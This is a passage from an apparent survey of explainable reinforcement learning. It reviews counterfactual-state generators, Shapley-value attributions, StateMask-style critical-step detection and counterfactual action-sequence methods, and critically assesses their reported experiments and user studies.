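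The sixty participants again had no expertise in machine learning. They watched a video of each agent, said which one had a malfunction, and chose from a list of four objects what it couldn't see. They then examined ten explanations for each agent and ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. Each explanation consisted of the original screen, an altered screen on which the agent would act differently, and a copy of the original with the differences highlighted. Finally, they saw a chart of their ticks and answered the two questions again.

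Thirty of the participants saw altered screens made by the generator, while the other 30 saw real frames instead. The program chose each real frame from 25 million recorded ones, picking the frame in which the agent had acted differently and whose internal state was closest to that of the current frame.

| | Generated states: before | After | Nearest real frames: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
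| Chose the flawed agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Chose the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Named the exact flaw | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

The share of participants who found the flawed agent rose from 57 to 90 per cent with generated states, but fell from 63 to 47 per cent with real frames, a drop that was not statistically significant. Often none of the 25 million real frames was close to the current screen, so the frames shown differed from it in many irrelevant ways. In some, the flawed agent's ship was in a different position, which hid the flaw.

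The published p-value of $10^{-9}$ for the improvement with generated states is far too small for these counts. An exact test that accounts for the same people answering twice gives a value between 0.002 and 0.02, depending on how many switched away from the right answer. The improvement is still good evidence, and so is the difference between the two groups at the end.

It is less clear what caused the improvement. The ship never moved in the generated pictures for the flawed agent, so participants could find the flaw by noticing this, without understanding why the agent preferred one action to another. Participants who saw generated states most often said they had relied mainly on the highlights, and several said the final chart had influenced them. Olson and colleagues also raised $\lambda$ from 50 to 100 for the flawed agent to make the changes in its pictures more visible, so the two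 agents' pictures differed partly because of the settings.

### Treating actions as image domains

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023, with Olson as a co-author) replaced this design with a simpler one. It treats each action as a domain, the set of all screens on which the agent takes that action. Generating a counterfactual state then resembles a known image-editing problem, such as turning a horse in a photograph into a zebra without changing the background. The method uses StarGAN, a network that translates images between several domains.

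Its generator $G$ receives a screen $s$ and a wanted action $a'$ and draws a new screen. Its discriminator judges whether a screen is real and also predicts the agent's action on it. The generator minimises

$$L_G=L_{adv}+\lambda_{cls}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log D_{cls}(a'\mid G(s,a'))\big]+\lambda_{rec}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert s-G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1 .$$

The first term rewards screens that look real. The second rewards screens on which the discriminator predicts the wanted action. The third penalises any difference between the original screen and the new screen after it is translated back to the original action $a$, which discourages unnecessary changes.

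The method needs only recorded screens and actions, so it works with any agent. Huber and colleagues cleaned the recordings by removing random actions and duplicate screens, and gave each action the same number of examples. Without these steps, the share of pictures that produced the intended action fell from 59 to 45 per cent for one of the Pacman agents.

The generator is still trained without the agent, using a discriminator that only imitates it. Huber and colleagues therefore gave the generated images to the agent and counted how often it took the intended action. The table compares their method with the earlier one on three Pacman agents trained with different rewards and the two Space Invaders agents from the study with the hidden ship.

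| Agent | Wanted action: new method | Earlier method | Pixel values unchanged: new method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman, standard rewards | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Pacman, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Pacman, rewarded for surviving | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, can't see its ship | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

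The new method also made smaller changes on average and took about 0.01 seconds per picture. The earlier method, which has to search for each picture, took between 0.02 and 6.2 seconds.

The earlier method's figures are close to chance. The Pacman agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents have six, so if an agent's response were unrelated to the wanted action, and all wanted actions were equally common, the two would match about 20 per cent of the time in Pacman and 17 per cent in Space Invaders. The gap between the altered internal state and the picture was therefore a serious problem in practice. Huber and colleagues give the same explanation, that nothing in the earlier method's training forces the finished picture to make the agent take the wanted action.

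In the study with the hidden ship, most of the pictures probably didn't show states in which the agent would have acted differently, yet they helped people find the flaw. Huber and colleagues suggest that the earlier method is good at separating objects related to the action from objects that aren't, which is enough to reveal an object the agent never sees.

The check is imperfect because it shows the agent a game in which nothing moves. The agent expects four frames, so Huber and colleagues repeated one picture four times. The lack of motion alone could change the agent's action. Repeating the original screen four times would show how often it does.

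### Better understanding without more satisfaction

Huber and colleagues then tested whether counterfactual states help people recognise strategies, which is harder than noticing an ignored object. They recruited 90 people online and showed them five important moments from each Pacman agent's play. One group saw only the original screens, while the other two groups each also saw counterfactual states from one of the two methods. Participants in these two groups could move a slider to blend the original screen into the altered one.

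For each agent, participants chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. They received a point if they picked the right object, such as ghosts for the agent rewarded for surviving, and no wrong ones. Out of 3 points, the group without counterfactual states averaged 0.80, the group with the earlier method 1.18, and the group with the new method 1.65. The group with the new method scored significantly higher than either of the others. Huber and colleagues had expected the earlier method's pictures to mislead people, but the group that saw them scored higher than the group without any.

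Exclusions may have affected the comparison. Huber and colleagues removed nobody from the group without counterfactual states, two people from the earlier method's group and seven from the new method's. One reason for removal was not looking at any counterfactual states for at least one of the agents. This could only apply to the last two groups, so the people left in them may have been more attentive.

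Understanding the agents better didn't help people decide which one to trust with a task. The groups did about equally well when participants chose which of two agents should play for them, whether the goal was to score more points or to survive longer. The choice also requires knowledge of the game. The agent rewarded for surviving lasted about 6,490 steps on average but scored only 944 points, while the agent with standard rewards lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036. The second agent scored more because eating blue ghosts earns so many points. Someone who correctly recognises the cautious strategy could still expect it to score higher.

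Counterfactual states didn't make people more satisfied either. In the task about strategies, satisfaction averaged 3.77 out of 5 without counterfactual states and 3.20 with the earlier method, a significant difference. The new method did no better than showing none. Some participants complained about visual errors in the pictures, which also take effort to interpret.

### Restricting the edit with a saliency map

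Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, changed the training in three ways. Their generator draws all four frames, so moving objects can have consistent positions and nobody has to repeat a frame. It also receives a saliency map $m$ of the original screen, with values between 0 and 1. And they run the actual agent on the generated frames during training. Two of the losses are

$$L_{cls}=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big],\qquad L_{fuse}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (s-s')\odot(1-m)\rVert_1 .$$

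The first loss trains the generator to produce frames in which the agent itself is likely to choose the wanted action. The second loss penalises changes outside the salient regions. For example, changing a pixel by 0.5 adds 0.05 to this loss if the pixel's saliency is 0.9, but 0.45 if its saliency is 0.1. Another loss trains the generator to predict the saliency map of the new frames. The maps come from Eigen-CAM, which uses the agent's internal activations, so the method requires access to the agent's network.

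Samadi and colleagues tested it on agents that drive a simulated car on a highway and at a roundabout. The agents can change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on as before. Each cell gives the results for agents trained with DQN, PPO and A2C, in that order.

| Method | Highway: wanted action | Highway: pixel values changed | Roundabout: wanted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 99.8, 80.6, 88.4% | 99.3, 88.6, 89.3% | Training failed |
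| Huber and colleagues | 73.9, 75.2, 78.1% | 79.5, 73.4, 59.3% | 81.7, 73.1, 28.1% |
| SAFE-RL | 100, 99.97, 99.0% | 57.9, 52.4, 48.9% | 100, 99.9, 60.0% |

SAFE-RL produced the wanted action most often in both settings. On the highway, it also changed the fewest pixel values. At the roundabout, the method of Huber and colleagues changed every pixel value, but by much less on average than SAFE-RL did.

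Samadi and colleagues also trained versions without one or both of the new losses for the DQN agent on the highway. With neither the restriction to salient regions nor the prediction of the new saliency map, the agent took the wanted action in 77.4 per cent of cases. Adding the restriction made the edits smaller, reducing the share of changed pixel values from 78.2 to 55.5 per cent, but only raised the success rate to 81.4 per cent. Adding the prediction instead mostly made the edits more effective, raising the success rate to 94.5 per cent.

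The generated images look sensible. To make one agent move into the right lane instead of continuing in its own, SAFE-RL put a car in front of it. For the same change, the method of Huber and colleagues moved a car off the road on the other side. Another agent was speeding up. To make it go left, SAFE-RL blocked the lanes ahead and to the right, and to make it slow down, SAFE-RL surrounded it with cars. Samadi and colleagues conclude that this agent's policy is rational.

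The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because training a generator against the agent itself can produce adversarial patterns. In the highway pictures, the visible change was often only a car or two, but about half the pixel values changed, so the cars may not be what altered the action. Putting a car in the same place in the simulator and having the simulator redraw the screen would test this. Restricting changes to salient regions also has a drawback: if the saliency map misses something the agent relies on, the loss discourages the generator from changing it.

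The results on Atari games show why the generated images need checking as well as the success rate. In Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, the method of Olson and colleagues produced the wanted action in every test for the DQN and PPO agents, far more often than it did in the comparison by Huber and colleagues. But Samadi and colleagues found that it had overfitted and drew the same scenes repeatedly. A generator that has memorised one convincing screen for each action can succeed every time without explaining anything about the current game state. SAFE-RL produced the wanted action in only 46 to 57 per cent of tests in Space Invaders and 39 to 43 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man.

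Samadi and colleagues didn't test their pictures with people. They argue that smaller, more realistic edits should be easier to understand, and cite the two earlier studies, which tested different pictures.

### World models that run backwards

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, generate the state by working backward from an action's predicted outcome. Their agent has a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. They train a second network on the same experience in reverse order to predict the previous state from the next state and the action. To explain why the agent didn't take action $a'$, they use the first network to predict the outcome of $a'$, and the second to generate an earlier state from which the agent would have taken $a'$.

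Singh and colleagues tested this with 70 people, who watched an agent fail to make coffee in a game world because an object had been moved, blocked or removed. Participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both correctly. One group saw a video and four snapshots. The other also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot, showing what the agent would have needed to see. The researchers report that the second group understood the failures significantly better, with more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort.

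The task suited the explanation unusually well because Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agent to a room that stayed the same throughout training. A network trained on that experience will tend to generate pictures of the room as it used to be, and people can compare these with the new room to see what changed. The result shows that such pictures can help people find a change in the environment, but it gives less reason to expect the same for an agent that has learned to cope with many different rooms. Singh and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the agent, whereas Huber and colleagues tested whether people chose the right one. Since the agent had just failed four times, more trust isn't clearly an improvement.

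### Whether the state could occur in play

A realistic picture can still show an impossible state. The screen with two submarines could never occur in the game, while other screens could occur but not from the current state. In one of Olson and colleagues' introductory examples, the ship has moved and a damaged barrier is whole again. Barriers don't repair themselves during a round, so the agent could have seen this screen earlier but can't reach it by playing on.

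In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) measured how often a generator breaks such rules. They adapted GANterfactual-RL to work with lists of numbers and applied it to an agent that moves bikes between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing system. Each state has 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. They compared the generator with three versions of RACCER, a method that searches for states the agent can reach through a sequence of actions. The table gives results for 100 states.

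| | GANterfactual-RL | Three versions of RACCER |
|---|---|---|
| Found a counterfactual state | 99% | 99% |
| Plausible states | 82% | 100% |
| Share of features changed | 69% | 31 to 59% |
| Training beforehand | About 50,000 seconds | None |
| Time per state | Under 0.001 seconds | 35 to 191 seconds |

Training the generator saves time over the fastest search only after about 1,400 explanations. But even a 35-second wait may be too long for someone who needs an answer immediately.

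A state counted as plausible if no station held more bikes than its capacity, lent out more than its capacity, or had a shortage as large as its capacity. Of the generator's states, 18 per cent were implausible. Some of the other 82 per cent may also be impossible, because a state could stay within every station's capacity and still contain more bikes than the system owns. The search avoids this problem by running the simulator.

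Finding a counterfactual state was also easier here than in the Atari tests, because Gajcin and colleagues accepted any change of action and the agent has 250 possible actions (five sources, five destinations and ten numbers of bikes). A state in which the agent moves seven bikes instead of six would count, although it would tell an operator very little. They didn't test the explanations with people, which they name as a limitation.

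Editing the simulator's variables avoids the generator's visual errors. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, do this in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which a player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. They added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe, and in 95.6 per cent of the tested states the agent's value estimate was highest when both were present. They did not measure the agent's actions. Such edits can also create unlikely situations, such as an agent at the start of a game with the inventory of a much later stage.

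Generators are also improving. *Look Back* (2026) turns a diffusion model of Chrome's dinosaur game into a generator of counterfactual frames. It checks how realistic the frames are and how large the change is, but uses the frames to train agents rather than to explain them. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the agent's actions instead of the state.

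Whether a generated state has to be possible depends on the question. Feeding an impossible screen to the agent can still show that the network's output depends on an object. But a screen with two submarines is off-distribution, so the agent's action on it is weak evidence of how it plays. Someone who wants to know what to change in the world to get a different action needs a state that can occur. One way to check a generated screen is to place the simulator's objects in the same positions and let it draw the frames. If the simulator can't represent the state, the screen is impossible. If it can, and the agent takes the wanted action on the redrawn frames, the visible objects are enough to explain the change without hidden patterns in the generated picture. Even then, the agent may be unable to reach that state from its current one.

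## Perturbing actions and whole episodes

Most of the methods described so far change what an agent sees at one step and record its output at that step. They can't explain an action that the agent takes for its later effects. For example, an agent might walk past a coin to fetch a key because it will need the key at a door fifty steps later. Erasing the key may change the action, but it doesn't show what the agent gains from the detour, and the door can't be erased if it isn't on the screen yet.

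To measure later effects, researchers keep the perturbation recipe but record the return instead of the network's output. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi'$ is the policy after the perturbation, the expected loss is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_0]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[G_0].$$

The perturbation can hide a feature, replace some actions with random ones, or replace a whole sequence of actions. Each measurement requires playing the episode to its end, usually many times.

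### A sign that matters two steps later

An agent starts in the southernmost square of a north-south corridor three squares long. From the northernmost square, a step west or east leaves the corridor and ends the episode. A sign visible from every square shows W or E with equal probability. Leaving on the side shown earns 10 points, leaving on the other earns nothing, and every action costs 1 point. The trained agent goes north twice and then follows the sign, so its return is 10 − 3 = 7.

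In the first square, the agent goes north whatever the sign shows, so hiding the sign only there changes neither the action nor the return. If a researcher hides the sign for the whole episode, the agent has to guess when it reaches the top. It gets 7 half the time and −3 the other half, so its average return falls to 2.

### Shapley values for behaviour, predictions and performance

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, turn this comparison into a general method called SVERL. They first define how the agent acts when it sees only a set $C$ of its features:

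$$\pi_C(a\mid s)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(a\mid s').$$

Here $s_C$ is the visible part of the state, and $p^\pi(s'\mid s_C)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s'$ among all the states that look the same. The agent's action probabilities are therefore averaged over the states it could be in.

Shapley values then divide the expected return among the features. The local version uses $\pi_C$ in the state being explained and the normal policy everywhere else, while the global version uses $\pi_C$ in every state. Shapley values can also divide the probability of an action to explain behaviour, or the value estimate to explain a prediction. The table gives all four sets of scores for the first square of the corridor.

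| What the scores divide up | Position | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of going north | 0.33 | 0 |
| Value estimate | −1 | 0 |
| Return, features hidden in this square only | 0.5 | 0 |
| Return, features hidden for the whole episode | 3 | 5 |

Only the last row shows that the agent needs the sign. Hiding the sign throughout lowers the return from 7 to 2 when the position is visible, and from 4 to −1 when the position is hidden. Both differences are 5, so the sign scores 5. The local version would also score the sign 5 in the top square, so it can find the dependence if someone examines the right state.

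Earlier researchers had mostly applied SHAP directly to an agent's policy or value function. Beechey and colleagues show why SHAP scores for the value function can mislead. In a grid where going north is always best, the vertical coordinate scored −0.5 in one square for the value of going north, although knowing it changes neither the action nor the return. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an optimal agent always draws. Its value estimate is therefore always zero, so every square scores zero, yet the agent has to see its opponent's marks to block a winning line. The performance scores were sensible in both games.

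Explaining behaviour can mislead in the opposite way, by highlighting a feature that has no effect on the return. Beechey and colleagues imagine an agent that turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. Both routes are equally short, so the sign determines the action but contributes nothing to the return.

Their largest test was a 4-by-4 version of Minesweeper with two hidden mines and about 175,000 states. In two successive positions, one square contributed far more to performance than any other, because only the number under it could show where the second mine was. In the first position the square was still unopened, and opening it was the best move. Several squares showed where the first mine was, so none of them was essential. The result is convincing because anyone who knows the rules can check it.

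Some scores are negative. In a taxi game, for example, knowing the destination before picking up the passenger lowered the expected return, because an agent that sees the destination but not the passenger's location drives towards the destination more often. The real agent always sees both, so the negative score describes the averaged policy $\pi_C$ and doesn't mean that seeing the destination harms the real agent.

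The averages also come from the original agent's experience. In the corridor, that agent spends one step in each square, so $\pi_C$ treats the three squares as equally likely when the position is hidden. An agent following $\pi_C$ would instead average 1.5 steps in each of the first two squares and 3 in the top one. An agent trained without its position could count its steps. The global score therefore measures how much this policy loses when a feature disappears, which can be more than an agent trained without that feature would lose.

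*BXRL* (2026) points out another limit. A feature can strongly affect what happens in the environment and still score zero if knowing it doesn't improve any decision. A headwind that slows every route equally would be an example.

Beechey and colleagues computed all their scores exactly, which is feasible only for small problems. Even their 16-square Minesweeper board has 65,536 possible sets of visible features. A later method, FastSVERL, trains a model to estimate the scores across many states at once, but *BXRL* notes that this introduces approximation error.

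### Finding the steps that matter

A researcher may first want to know which moments of a long episode deserve an explanation. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, look for the steps at which an agent could act at random without losing anything. They train a second network, the mask, that receives the same state as the agent and outputs 0 or 1. With 0, the agent's action stands. With 1, a random different action replaces it. If $\bar\pi$ is the original agent, $\pi_\theta$ the agent with the mask, and $\eta$ the expected return, the goal is

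$$\min_\theta\;\big|\eta(\pi_\theta)-\eta(\bar\pi)\big|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\text{mask output}]\ge c.$$

The constant $c$ sets the share of steps that the mask must randomise. Without it, the mask could always output 0 and reach a perfect score. The importance of a state is the probability that the trained mask outputs 0 there.

The obvious way to train the mask is to raise the return whenever it is below the target and lower it whenever it is above, but the return could then swing back and forth without settling. Cheng and colleagues instead limit each update:

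1. Estimate the original agent's return $\eta(\bar\pi)$.
2. Play with the current mask and estimate its return $\eta_{\text{old}}$.
3. Change the mask slightly to raise the return, but keep the new return below $2\eta(\bar\pi)-\eta_{\text{old}}$ by a small margin.
4. Adjust the weight on this limit and repeat from step 2.

If the target is 10 and the masked agent currently earns 7, the limit on its new return is just under 13. The new return then lies between 7 and 13, so its gap from the target can't grow beyond 3. In theory, the gap shrinks or stays the same at every update, but the program uses estimates of the returns.

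Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on ten games, including Pong, Connect 4, the card game DouDizhu and StarCraft II. The masked agents' returns differed from the originals by 5.17 per cent on average and 14.98 per cent at most. In Pong, the mask marked frames as most important when the ball was approaching the agent's paddle and least important when it was flying away. Greydanus and colleagues had found that their Pong agent's policy was most sensitive to changes in its memory at about the same moment, just before the ball hit the paddle. StateMask's measure is more useful because it shows that the agent's actions at that moment affect the result.

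For the main test, they used each method to choose the most important stretch of an episode, replayed the episode up to that stretch, made the agent act at random during it, and then let the agent finish normally. Randomizing the actions in the stretches StateMask chose changed the final reward most in all ten games. They also attacked the agents at 10 per cent of the steps, using different methods to choose the steps. The table gives the resulting change in the winning rate, in percentage points. EDGE fits a statistical model to recorded episodes, Value-max ranks states by their estimated value, and LazyMDP ranks them by how far the best action's value exceeds the average. You-Shall-Not-Pass is a contest between two simulated bodies.

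| Game | StateMask | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −84.9 | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −35.9 | −2.6 | −14.8 | −28.9 |
| Connect 4 | −35.4 | −33.3 | −26.3 | −22.6 |
| DouDizhu | −29.9 | −0.3 | −18.6 | −25.2 |
| StarCraft II | −83.0 | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 |

StateMask's lead is clear in three of the games. In Connect 4 and StarCraft II, it is small compared with the variation between runs.

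The replay test has the same weakness as testing black occlusion with black fill, because StateMask learns from random actions and the test uses them too. The problem is less serious here, since the claim is about how random actions affect the reward. But if one of ten actions is disastrous and the others are equally good, a random replacement is usually harmless, so the mask may mark the state as unimportant even though the agent must avoid that one action.

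In a user study, 41 people watched videos with the important steps highlighted and chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. StateMask received 71 per cent of the votes for a nearly optimal agent and 59 per cent for a weaker one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that StateMask helps people understand the agent's policy, but the study measured only whether people found the explanation plausible.

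They acknowledge that the method can miss states whose effects cancel out. If a random action at one step loses 5 points and a random action at another gains 5, the mask can randomise both without changing the return. This is most likely with a flawed agent, whose own actions are sometimes worse than random ones.

*RICE* (2024) simplifies the training to plain PPO with a bonus for every step that the mask randomises, and then trains the agent further, starting from the important states. In StateMask's repair experiment, retraining from such states had raised win rates by at most 2.4 points in the four games reported in the main text.

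*MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends the approach to several agents that learn in the same environment. The agents share information about which states they have masked, and the method adds a changing amount of random exploration, so that the masks cover more of the possible states. This addresses two limitations of StateMask described in the paper, its heavy computation and its narrow exploration. Sharing makes most sense when the agents have similar roles, because in a team game, for example, a moment that hardly matters to the goalkeeper may be decisive for the striker.

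### Asking about a different plan

A step's importance doesn't show what the agent gained by its choice. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) answers questions about why an agent follows its plan instead of an alternative. In the paper's example, an agent has to cross a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up.

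They turn the user's plan into a policy by adding a bonus $Q_I$ to the agent's action values $Q_t$:

$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a).$$

If going up is worth 6 and going right is worth 4, a bonus of 2.5 for going right makes the new policy choose it. The bonus has to make up for the reward lost by taking the user's action instead of the agent's, but the published formula appears to subtract the two rewards in the wrong order, which would penalise the user's action whenever it earns less. The bonus is multiplied by $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from the current state, so it fades and the agent gradually returns to its own policy.

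A model of the environment then simulates both policies for a number of steps. Classifiers translate the simulated states into terms such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap", and the explanation lists the consequences that occur under one policy but not the other.

When the environment is partly random, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable outcome at each step. This can hide the main reason for a choice. For example, if a route has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a trap at each of ten steps, the most probable outcome at every step is safe, but the overall chance of hitting a trap is about 65 per cent. They mention a full probabilistic model of the steps as an alternative.

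In their pilot survey, 82 people compared pairs of example explanations for the grid. They preferred explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action, and more information to less. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the best single action was usually obvious in this grid, so people may have found its explanation trivial. Contrastive explanations, which list only the differences, may not help either. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) describes a user study in which people often preferred complete explanations, which were never worse than contrastive ones, at least when they were of reasonable length.

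### Replaying an episode with the same luck

Simulating another plan shows what would usually happen, but someone looking back on a particular episode may want to know what would have happened that time. Suppose treatment A works for half of all patients and treatment B for 70 per cent, and A has just failed for one patient. That patient may be hard to treat, so B's chance of success for them could be lower than 70 per cent.

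Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, represent luck as a separate variable. At time $t$, every possible next state $s$ receives a random number $U_{t,s}$ from a Gumbel distribution, and the next state is

$$S_{t+1}=\arg\max_{s}\big\{\log P(s\mid S_t,A_t)+U_{t,s}\big\}.$$

This reproduces the original probabilities. Once we know an outcome, we can infer which random numbers could have produced it and reuse them with a different action. In the example, the model gives B a 40 per cent chance of success where A failed and a 100 per cent chance where A succeeded. The average over both cases is again 70 per cent.

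But if the model treats the luck under A and the luck under B as unrelated, B has a 70 per cent chance in both cases. Data on how often each treatment works can't distinguish the two models, because nobody observes both treatments in the same case. Tsirtsis and colleagues choose the Gumbel model because it has a plausible stability property. Under this model, an outcome that occurred doesn't change unless the new action makes another outcome relatively more likely. They acknowledge that the usefulness of their explanations depends heavily on this choice.

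Their explanation is the best sequence of actions that differs from the observed one in at most $k$ places. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest expected reward over the last $r$ steps from state $s$ with at most $c$ changes left. If $a$ is the observed action at that step, then

$$h(s,r,c)=\max\Big\{R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c),\;\max_{b\ne a}\Big[R(s,b)+\sum_{s'}P_\tau(s'\mid s,b)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Big]\Big\},$$

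where $P_\tau$ holds the probabilities after accounting for the observed luck. The first option keeps the observed action, and the second uses up one change. Working backwards from the last step avoids testing every sequence. With 20 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and three changes, there are 846,631 possible action sequences, while the calculation takes time in proportion to 20² × 10 × 20 × 3 = 240,000.

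They applied this to records of 73 people in therapy for depression. Each patient had 10 to 20 sessions, and the records gave the theme of each session and a score for symptom severity. Changing up to three themes would have improved the outcome only modestly for most patients, but by more than 3 per cent for 20 per cent of them. For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5 per cent. When a patient began to get worse, the suggested changes mostly replaced work on patterns of thinking with work on increasing activity. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial considered this sensible.

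There is little data to support such conclusions. Five levels of severity and eleven themes make 55 combinations, with an average of at most about 27 sessions each. Therapists also choose themes for reasons that the severity score doesn't record, so a theme may look effective because therapists used it with patients who were already improving.

The method also explains how a person's decisions turned out, rather than why a trained agent chose its actions. It would apply to an agent's recorded episodes if there were few enough states and actions. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (2023) extends the idea to continuous states. Once the randomness is fixed, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one sequence of states.

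### States the agent can reach

A generator can produce counterfactual states by changing a screen until the agent acts differently, but this doesn't check whether the agent could reach the changed state. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) argue that similarity in appearance is the wrong measure of closeness for an agent. Two states that differ by a single feature may be many actions apart, while a state that looks very different may be one action away. The environment may also change by chance while a user spends time and effort reaching the recommended state, so that the agent still doesn't take the wanted action.

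They also want the route to be typical of the agent. In their example, an agent can collect a red or a blue key before opening a door. The explanation that the agent would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key is true, but it is misleading if the agent nearly always picks up the blue one.

RACCER therefore searches for a sequence of actions $A=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ that leads from the current state $x$ to a state $x'$ in which the agent takes the wanted action $a'$. It minimises

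$$L=\alpha\,n+\beta\Big(1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(a_i\mid x_i)\Big)+\gamma\big(1-P(\text{the agent takes } a' \text{ in } x')\big).$$

The first term is the number of steps, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second is small when the agent would probably take these actions. The program computes each action's probability $p$ by applying the softmax to the agent's action values. If the agent would take each of two actions with probability 0.8, the second term is $1-0.64=0.36$. The third term is small when the sequence reliably leads to the wanted action. If nine out of ten simulations end with that action, the third term is 0.1.

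The search builds a tree of possible futures:

1. Start with the current state.
2. Follow promising branches to a state with no branches yet, sometimes choosing a branch that the search has rarely tried.
3. Try every action there in the simulator and add the resulting states to the tree.
4. Calculate $L$ for each new state, using repeated simulations for the third term, and pass the results back up the tree.
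5. After 300 rounds, keep the states in which the agent takes the wanted action and return the one with the lowest $L$.

One of the paper's formulas estimates the third term as the share of successful simulations, but the loss should use the share of failures. As printed, the formula would favour unreliable sequences, so it is probably a mistake. The estimate is also rough because it uses only ten simulations per sequence. If the true success rate is 90 per cent, the estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

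Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER on two small grids, Frozen Lake and one where an agent must line up with a dragon to shoot it. They report that it outperformed GANterfactual-RL on measures of similarity as well as on the new properties, and that people who saw its explanations understood and predicted the agents better. The advantage on the new properties is unsurprising, since RACCER optimises them directly. The user study is more informative because it tests people's predictions.

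Because the counterfactual must be a state that the agent's own policy is likely to reach, the best answer to "why didn't you shoot?" may be the state two steps later in which the agent will shoot anyway. This shows when the agent will shoot, but several things may have changed in those two steps, and the user still has to work out which of them mattered.

Gajcin and colleagues later added RACCER-Rewind, which returns to an earlier state and searches for different past actions that would have led to a different decision now. RACCER-Advance searches forwards from the present. Both replace the tree search with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects from a population of 100 action sequences. In the bike-sharing simulation, Advance was the fastest of the three versions and the tree search was the slowest. But the tree search changed only about half as many features as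 the other two, so its explanations may be easier to read.

*ACTER* (2024) looks backward from a failure to find several different action sequences that would have avoided it, and uses a highway driving task to test whether these sequences help people diagnose and correct the failure. The test is worthwhile because earlier studies of classifiers suggested that actionable counterfactuals can give people false confidence.

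### Questions in ordinary language

People rarely phrase their questions as a list of actions. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) translates a question into a simulation using five copies of a large language model, each with different instructions. One chooses the explanation tool, one writes any code it needs, one checks the code, one helps repair errors, and one describes the results. Kim, Chen and colleagues tested the system on an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in four connected tanks at the right level.

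A user can ask for a different action over a period of time, for a different rule, such as switching the pumps fully on or off, or for a different style. For a more cautious or more aggressive style, the system changes the recorded actions $a_t$ to

$$a'_t=a'_{t-1}+\alpha\,(a_t-a'_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the agent raises a pump's voltage from 2 to 6 and keeps it there. With $\alpha=0.5$, the voltage goes to 4, 5 and 5.5. With $\alpha=1.5$, it goes to 8, 5 and 6.5, so "aggressive" here means overshooting and then correcting. The formula uses the recorded actions, so the new voltages don't respond to the water levels they cause. A real cautious controller would respond to them, so the comparison may make caution look worse than it is.

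With GPT-4.1, the system chose the right tool for 96.7 per cent of the questions. This figure doesn't measure whether the final explanations were correct, which Kim and colleagues assessed only qualitatively. A language model can misread a chart, and a model that checks another model's code can make the same mistake. The simulated outcomes are easier to trust, because an engineer can inspect the code and rerun it.

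### Simulators, chance and shared credit

The analysis of recorded therapy sessions needs a model of how patients respond. All the other methods normally need a simulator. Cheng and colleagues expect developers of agents for dangerous tasks to have one already, since they need it for training. If there is no simulator, a learned model can replace it, but the alternative actions may lead to situations that were rare in the model's training data, where its predictions are least reliable.

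*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) trains a network to predict the return from a video of an episode, then masks frames to find which ones the prediction depends on. This requires only recordings, not a simulator. However, it explains the predictor, and a frame that shows a large lead on the scoreboard can help predict a win without having caused it.

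Averaging over chance takes many episodes when the effect is small. If returns have a standard deviation of 10, measuring a difference with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 3,200 episodes with the perturbation and 3,200 without it. Using the same random numbers for both sets can greatly reduce the number needed. If this makes the paired returns correlate at 0.9, about 320 pairs are enough. The reduction is smaller when the perturbation changes the course of the game early, because the same random numbers then apply to different situations.

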